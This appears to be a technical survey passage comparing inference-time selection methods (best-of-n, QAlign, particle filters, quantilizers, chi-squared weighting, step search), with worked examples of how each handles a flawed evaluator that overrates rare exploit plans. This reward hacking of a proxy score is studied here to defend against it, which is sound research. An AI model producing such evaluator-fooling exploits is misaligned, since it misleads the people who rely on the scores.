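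Puri and colleagues state a theorem that the weighted share of correct particles is an unbiased estimate of accuracy under their target distribution. This can't hold for every number of particles, because with only one, the filter has nothing to choose between and returns an ordinary sample from the base model.

Golowich and colleagues' theorem also assumes that the scores for finished solutions are correct, so it covers an evaluator that misjudges partial solutions but not one that gives a high score to a finished exploit.

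In a further experiment on ten MATH500 problems, Golowich and colleagues changed how sharply the evaluator distinguished between partial solutions. Scores that matched the ideal target less closely often led to higher accuracy. They suspect that sharper scores are better at eliminating wrong partial solutions. If so, part of the filter's success comes from selecting strongly, as beam search does, rather than from sampling faithfully. This is in some tension with the benefits of annealing, which weakens selection. A filter might do best with weak selection early and strong selection later, but Golowich and colleagues did not vary sharpness over the course of a solution.

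### Revising a complete answer

QAlign, the sampler that Faria and Smith developed, needs no scores for partial solutions. It starts with a complete answer from the base model and repeats three steps:

1. Choose a random position in the current answer.
2. Keep everything before that position and have the model write a new ending.
3. Accept the new answer with the probability below, or else keep the old one.

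min{1, exp((s_new − s_old)/β) · L_old/L_new}

Here s is the score and L is the length in tokens. At β = 1, QAlign always accepts an equally long answer with a higher score, and accepts an equally long one that scores 2 points lower about 14% of the time. The length ratio is needed because a longer answer has more positions at which a revision could start. The base model's probabilities cancel out of the formula because the base model writes the new endings, so QAlign can work with a model that provides only text.

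The sequence of answers is a Markov chain, in which each answer depends only on the one before it. In the long run, the chain visits each answer in proportion to its probability under the tilted distribution, so it has the same weakness. If the chain reaches an exploit that scores 8β above everything else, it will accept an equally long replacement only about once in 3,000 attempts.

Faria and Smith chose β so that the chain accepted about half of its proposals on 128 training problems. This method doesn't require measuring accuracy at different temperatures, but it doesn't show whether exploits are likely at the chosen β.

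The first QAlign experiment used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a reward model trained specifically for maths, with 4,096 solutions per problem. On GSM8K, best-of-n improved at first and briefly outperformed QAlign, but then its error rate began to rise. A plain majority vote soon stopped improving, while QAlign continued to improve.

The reward model was less reliable on GSM-Symbolic, which alters GSM8K problems by changing numbers or adding irrelevant clauses. Even with a lot of compute, QAlign only matched the plain vote, which ignores the reward model's scores. It did avoid the losses that the poor evaluator caused for best-of-n.

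### How much of QAlign's lead comes from voting?

QAlign takes a vote over all the answers in its chain and returns the most common one. Best-of-n doesn't vote, so a comparison between the two methods changes both how answers are sampled and how the final one is chosen.

To help separate the effects, Faria and Smith ran a second experiment using Tülu 3, an openly available 8-billion-parameter model, with a general reward model and 1,024 samples per question. Weighted voting draws independent answers, as best-of-n does, but gives each a vote proportional to exp(s/β).

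| Benchmark | Best-of-n | Plain vote | Weighted vote | QAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 31.6 | 49.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 |
| GSM8K | 74.3 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 87.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.3 | 43.7 | 46.1 | 51.5 |
| MMLU-Redux | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 |
| IFEval | 59.3 | 72.6 | 49.5 | 75.4 |
| Average | 53.5 | 62.3 | 59.2 | 67.1 |

QAlign averages 13.6 points higher than best-of-n. The plain vote, which never uses the reward model, averages 8.8 points higher than best-of-n, nearly two thirds of QAlign's lead.

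Voting can defend against rare exploits no matter which sampler produces the answers. Suppose the base model gives the right answer 40% of the time, spreads most of its errors over many different answers, and produces a top-scoring exploit once in 1,000 draws. With 1,024 draws, best-of-n returns the exploit 64% of the time. In a plain vote, the exploit would get about one vote and the right answer about 410.

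This protection disappears if the exploit becomes common, as it can in the tilted distribution. Voting also fails when the base model's most common answer is wrong, because extra draws then make the wrong answer more likely to win. TruthfulQA, which contains misleading questions, is the only benchmark in the table where the plain vote did worse than best-of-n.

Weighted voting is the closest comparison for QAlign because both aim at the same distribution and end with a vote. Weighted voting did worse on average than the plain vote, but only because of IFEval, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions. IFEval answers are open-ended, so Faria and Smith replaced the vote with a rule that picks the answer whose wording is most similar to the others. On the other four benchmarks, the averages are 52.1 for best-of-n, 59.7 for the plain vote, 61.6 for the weighted vote and 65.0 for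 QAlign. Replacing best-of-n with a plain vote adds 7.6 points, weighting the votes by score adds 1.9, and sampling with the Markov chain adds 3.3.

The last gain is plausible because weighted voting can waste most of its samples. If scores are normal with standard deviation σ, the effective sample size of n weighted votes is about n · exp(−σ²/β²). For 1,024 votes, this is about 377 when σ = β but only about 2 when σ = 2.5β. The result then depends on a few high-scoring answers, much as in best-of-n. QAlign generates new answers from the high-scoring region. Successive answers often share their opening, however, so they provide less information than independent ones.

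The table can't fully separate the effects of sampling and voting because it doesn't include a version of QAlign that returns one answer from the chain. Such a version would test the claim that sampling in proportion to scores avoids over-optimization. The results do show that QAlign's sampler improves a vote, but by less than the comparison with best-of-n suggests.

The particle-filter studies by Puri, Giannone, Golowich and their colleagues don't have this problem. Their filters return the finished solution with the highest score, as best-of-n does, and Puri and colleagues' filter also beat a plain majority vote in every comparison. But because the filters choose the final solution by score, adding particles still increases selection pressure. These studies used at most 128 particles, compared with 4,096 samples in the GSM8K experiment, so they don't show whether a particle filter would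 avoid the decline seen with best-of-n there.

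## One flawed evaluator under each planner: a worked comparison

Published experiments usually change the task, the base model or the evaluator along with the planner. An invented example can hold everything except the planner fixed. It has three kinds of plan:

| Kind of plan | Base probability | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.99% | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 1% | 2 | 2 |
| Exploit | 0.01% | 4 | −5 |

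The evaluator is exactly right about 9,999 plans in 10,000 and overrates the other by 9 points. A random plan is worth about 0.02 on average. In the next table, each planner uses the setting that maximizes the average true value of the plans it chooses.

| Planner | Best setting | Chance of returning an exploit | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full maximization | none | 100% | −5.00 |
| Tilted distribution | β = 0.70 | 2.6% | 0.16 |
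| Best-of-n | n = 335 | 3.3% | 1.70 |
| Chi-squared weighting | β = 0.0204 | 2.0% | 1.86 |
| Quantilizer | top 1.01% | 1.0% | 1.93 |

Best-of-n returns an exploit unless all n draws miss it, which happens with probability 0.9999^n. It returns an ordinary plan only if every draw is ordinary, with probability 0.9899^n. Its average true value is therefore

V(n) = 2 · (0.9999^n − 0.9899^n) − 5 · (1 − 0.9999^n)

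This is 1.21 at n = 100, peaks at 1.70 at n = 335, and then falls to 1.33 at n = 1,000, zero at about n = 3,365, and −2.42 at n = 10,000.

The tilted distribution does badly because an exploit scores twice as much as a good plan. If a temperature multiplies the odds of a good plan against an ordinary one by some factor, it multiplies the odds of an exploit by the square of that factor. Good plans become as common as ordinary ones when the factor reaches 99, at β = 0.435. By then the exploit's odds have risen about 9,800-fold, so all three kinds of plan are about equally likely and the average true value is roughly −1. Soft best-of-n can avoid this because it picks from a limited number of draws. With 335 draws and a temperature near zero, it is the same as best-of-335 and has an average true value of 1.70.

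The quantilizer gives equal weight to every plan above its cutoff, so exploits keep their original share of those plans, one in 101. Chi-squared weighting increases a plan's weight linearly with its score. Here it gives an exploit twice the weight of a good plan, which raises the exploits' share to about one in 51.

### Changing the exploit's rarity and score

The next table shows results for four cases that differ in how common exploits are and how high they score, with every planner retuned for each case. Full maximization gets −5 in all four.

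| Planner | 1 in 1,000, score 4 | 1 in 10,000, score 4 | 1 in a million, score 4 | 1 in 10,000, score 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted distribution | 0.02 | 0.16 | 1.40 | 1.88 |
| Best-of-n | 0.68 | 1.70 | 1.99 | 1.70 |
| Chi-squared weighting | 0.83 | 1.86 | 2.00 | 1.93 |
| Quantilizer | 1.36 | 1.93 | 2.00 | 1.93 |

Lowering the exploit's score to 2.1 doesn't affect best-of-n or the quantilizer, because the exploit still ranks first, but it greatly changes the tilted distribution. At β = 0.2, tilting multiplies the base model's ratio of good plans to ordinary plans by about 22,000, and its ratio of exploits to good plans by only 1.65. Tilting now beats best-of-n, although it did much worse than best-of-n when the exploit scored 4.

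If the exploit's score fell by another 0.2, to 1.9, it would rank below the good plans. Full maximization would then return a good plan every time, raising the true value of the chosen plan from −5 to 2. Tilting's results would change much less, because they depend on how far apart the scores are, not just on which is higher.

The best temperature varies in the same way in practice. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* tested soft best-of-n on robot policies with 75 candidate actions and several types of evaluator error. Without selection, the robot completed 43.8% of tasks safely. The better temperatures raised this by 8 to 9 percentage points, and very soft selection lost most of the gain. No single temperature was best for both task completion and safety under every type of error.

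### Building the exploit step by step

So far we have treated each plan as a single unit. Now suppose the exploit consists of four moves, each of which the base model proposes 10% of the time, so the exploit's base probability is still one in 10,000. A greedy step search draws eight candidates for each move and keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-8 also generates 32 moves in total, but scores only finished plans.

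If the evaluator gives the top score to every move of the exploit, the search follows it whenever the exploit's next move is among the eight candidates. This happens with probability 1 − 0.9^8 ≈ 57% at each step, so the search completes the four-step exploit 0.57^4 ≈ 10.5% of the time. Best-of-8 returns the exploit about 0.08% of the time, and best-of-n would need about 1,100 draws to match the search's rate.

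He and colleagues measure this difference by dividing 1 by the base probability, which here gives 10 for the right move and 10,000 for the complete plan. They count the difference as an advantage of step search because they are considering the best plan, but the arithmetic is the same for a plan that exploits the evaluator.

In language models, step search raises scores faster than choosing among complete responses. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, had a model write several versions of each block of text and keep the one that a value function scored highest. This method matched the reward of best-of-n with up to 10 times fewer candidates. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that choosing among four versions of each 16-token block achieved a higher worst-case reward than choosing among 16 complete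 responses. Both papers measure the reward being optimized, so the results would be the same whether the gains came from better text or from exploits.

The search finds the exploit so often only because the exploit's early moves already score well. The next table varies this assumption. An unremarkable move gets the same score as the alternatives, and the search breaks ties at random.

| Scores of the exploit's moves | Step search returns it | Best-of-8 returns it |
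|---|---|---|
| All four score highest | 10.5% | 0.08% |
| First unremarkable, other three highest | 1.8% | 0.08% |
| First three unremarkable, last one highest | 0.06% | 0.08% |
| First scores lowest, other three highest | 1 in 540 million | 0.08% |

In the last row, step search takes the exploit's first move only if all eight candidates are that move. Best-of-8 never scores the first move separately, so its chance of choosing the exploit stays the same. Step search is therefore much riskier than best-of-n when the evaluator scores an exploit highly from the start, and much safer when the evaluator scores it low at first and highly only once it is complete.

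A greedy search takes the highest-scoring move at each step, however small the margin. A score that is 0.01 too high can mislead it just as one that is 5 too high can, so the individual errors need not look serious. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* describes how seemingly harmless errors in a step-level evaluator can grow into catastrophic failures over the course of a solution.

A good plan with a low-scoring first move would be lost, like the exploit in the last row. The search can also lose good plans when the scores are only noisy. He et al. construct an example in which beam search ranks partial solutions by their estimated probability under the base model. If the best next token has a probability of 1%, the search can lose the best answer at least half the time, even with as many as 625 samples per step, because rare tokens that happen to turn up in the sample crowd it out. Discarding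 tokens with very low estimated probabilities greatly reduces the number of samples needed.

### What counts as a fair comparison

Planners compared at their best settings differ in how much they compute, how high they score and how far they move from the base distribution. Matching them on any one of these can change the ranking.

The comparison below returns to complete plans and the original scores, and matches each planner to best-of-99 in three ways. To match compute, each planner draws 99 plans on average. The quantilizer can draw plans until one scores at least 2 and return that plan, a procedure that Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat. The tilted and chi-squared planners use rejection sampling, and the count excludes any draws needed to compute their weights. To match proxy score, every planner averages 1.29. To match KL divergence, every planner moves 3.61 nats from the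 base distribution, and tiny differences in score put all the plans in a fixed order.

| Planner | Equal compute | Equal proxy score | Equal KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-99 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Tilted distribution | 0.14 | −0.25 | −1.05 |
| Chi-squared weighting | 0.95 | 1.18 | 1.62 |
| Quantilizer | 1.93 | 1.23 | 0.72 |

The plans and the evaluator are the same in every column, but the rankings differ. The quantilizer comes first at equal compute and at equal proxy score but third at equal KL divergence, where chi-squared weighting moves from third to first.

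Beirami and colleagues found the same reversal between best-of-n and rewind-and-repeat when they compared win rates, meaning how often the evaluator scores a method's output above a random draw. Their formulas give rewind-and-repeat a win rate of 99.5% with 99 draws on average, compared with at most 99.0% for best-of-99. At a KL divergence of 3.61 nats, rewind-and-repeat falls to 98.6%. They conclude that best-of-n makes better use of a KL budget and rewind-and-repeat of a compute budget.

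The KL column also depends on how the planners break ties, which has no practical importance. Ordinary plans are all worth the same, but a fixed order among them makes a planner favour some over others, and this adds to the KL divergence. If the planners break ties at random each time, best-of-99 has a KL divergence of only 2.26 nats. At that divergence, the quantilizer gets 1.22, best-of-99 gets 1.20 and chi-squared weighting gets 1.18, the same ranking as at equal proxy score. Gao and colleagues warn against comparing methods by KL divergence, and this is a small example of the problem behind their warning.

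Equal proxy score has a simple interpretation in this example. The score is right for every plan except exploits, which it overstates by 9, so

average true value = average proxy score − 9 · (chance of returning an exploit)

At the same average score, the ranking therefore depends only on how often each planner returns an exploit. This makes proxy score a good basis for comparing which planner is most prone to returning exploits. But it ignores the number of draws, so a planner that needs a million draws to reach a score of 1.29 would look as good as one that needs 99.

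Comparing planners at equal compute comes closest to the choice a developer faces, but the result depends on what the developer counts as compute and knows in advance. Rewind-and-repeat requires knowing beforehand which score marks the top 1.01% of plans. The sampled quantilizer that Sriraman and Block propose estimates this score from its own draws. With up to 99 draws, it keeps only the best plan, so it is identical to best-of-n. With 335 draws, it chooses among the top four, which often include an ordinary plan, and its average true value is 1.40, compared with 1.70 for best-of-335. The ranking reverses at 10,000 draws, where the quantilizer chooses among the top 101 and averages 1.85, while best-of-n has fallen to −2.42.

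A comparison may also leave out the computation used for training. Faria and Smith plotted error against computation at test time, and one of their baselines was a model fine-tuned on preference data. Their plot does not include the fine-tuning, which took about 1.75 × 10^19 operations. This omission matters little if the developer will use the model billions of times, but a lot if the developer needs only a few answers.

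Step search appears much more dangerous when compared with best-of-n at equal compute than at equal KL divergence. With eight candidates per step, it returned the four-move exploit about 130 times as often as best-of-8, which uses the same compute. Mudgal and colleagues bound the KL divergence of this kind of search by multiplying the best-of-n formula by the number of blocks, which gives 4 · (ln 8 − 7/8) ≈ 4.82 nats. The best-of-n formula gives almost the same value for best-of-335, which returns the exploit 3.3% of the time. At equal KL by these formulas, step search is therefore only about three times as likely to return the exploit.

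### Choosing the settings without knowing the true values

Choosing the best settings in the first comparison required knowing the true value of every kind of plan. Developers don't have this information, and a badly guessed setting affects each planner differently. The next table shows what happens when selection is ten times too weak or ten times too strong.

| Planner | Ten times too weak | Best setting | Ten times too strong |
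|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n (n = 34, 335, 3,350) | 0.56 | 1.70 | 0.01 |
| Chi-squared weighting (β = 0.204, 0.0204, 0.00204) | 0.20 | 1.86 | 1.25 |
| Quantilizer (top 10.1%, 1.01%, 0.101%) | 0.19 | 1.93 | 1.31 |

Of the planners compared, best-of-n loses the least performance when selection is too weak and the most when it is too strong. A developer who is unsure how strongly to select would therefore do better with a quantilizer if they expect to overshoot, and with best-of-n if they expect to undershoot.

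Testing a sample of plans can help only if the sample contains the exploit. Khalaf and colleagues tested HedgeTune, their algorithm for setting n, with 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. A sample of that size would miss a one-in-10,000 exploit for 28% of prompts. For those prompts, true value would appear to rise with n and level off at 2, giving no reason to stop increasing n. Pooling the prompts would reveal that exploits exist, but not which prompts have more of them than average.

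Caution leads to worse results when the evaluator is right. Suppose the rare plan that scores 4 is really worth 4. Full maximization now gets 4 and best-of-10,000 gets 3.26, but the quantilizer and chi-squared weighting, at the settings that were best before, get only 2.02 and 2.04. *From Curiosity to Caution* argues that the chi-squared method is too conservative in practice and rejects responses that are unusual but truly better. Both versions of the example have the same base probabilities and proxy scores, so a developer who sees only those cannot tell whether full maximization would be the best planner or the worst.
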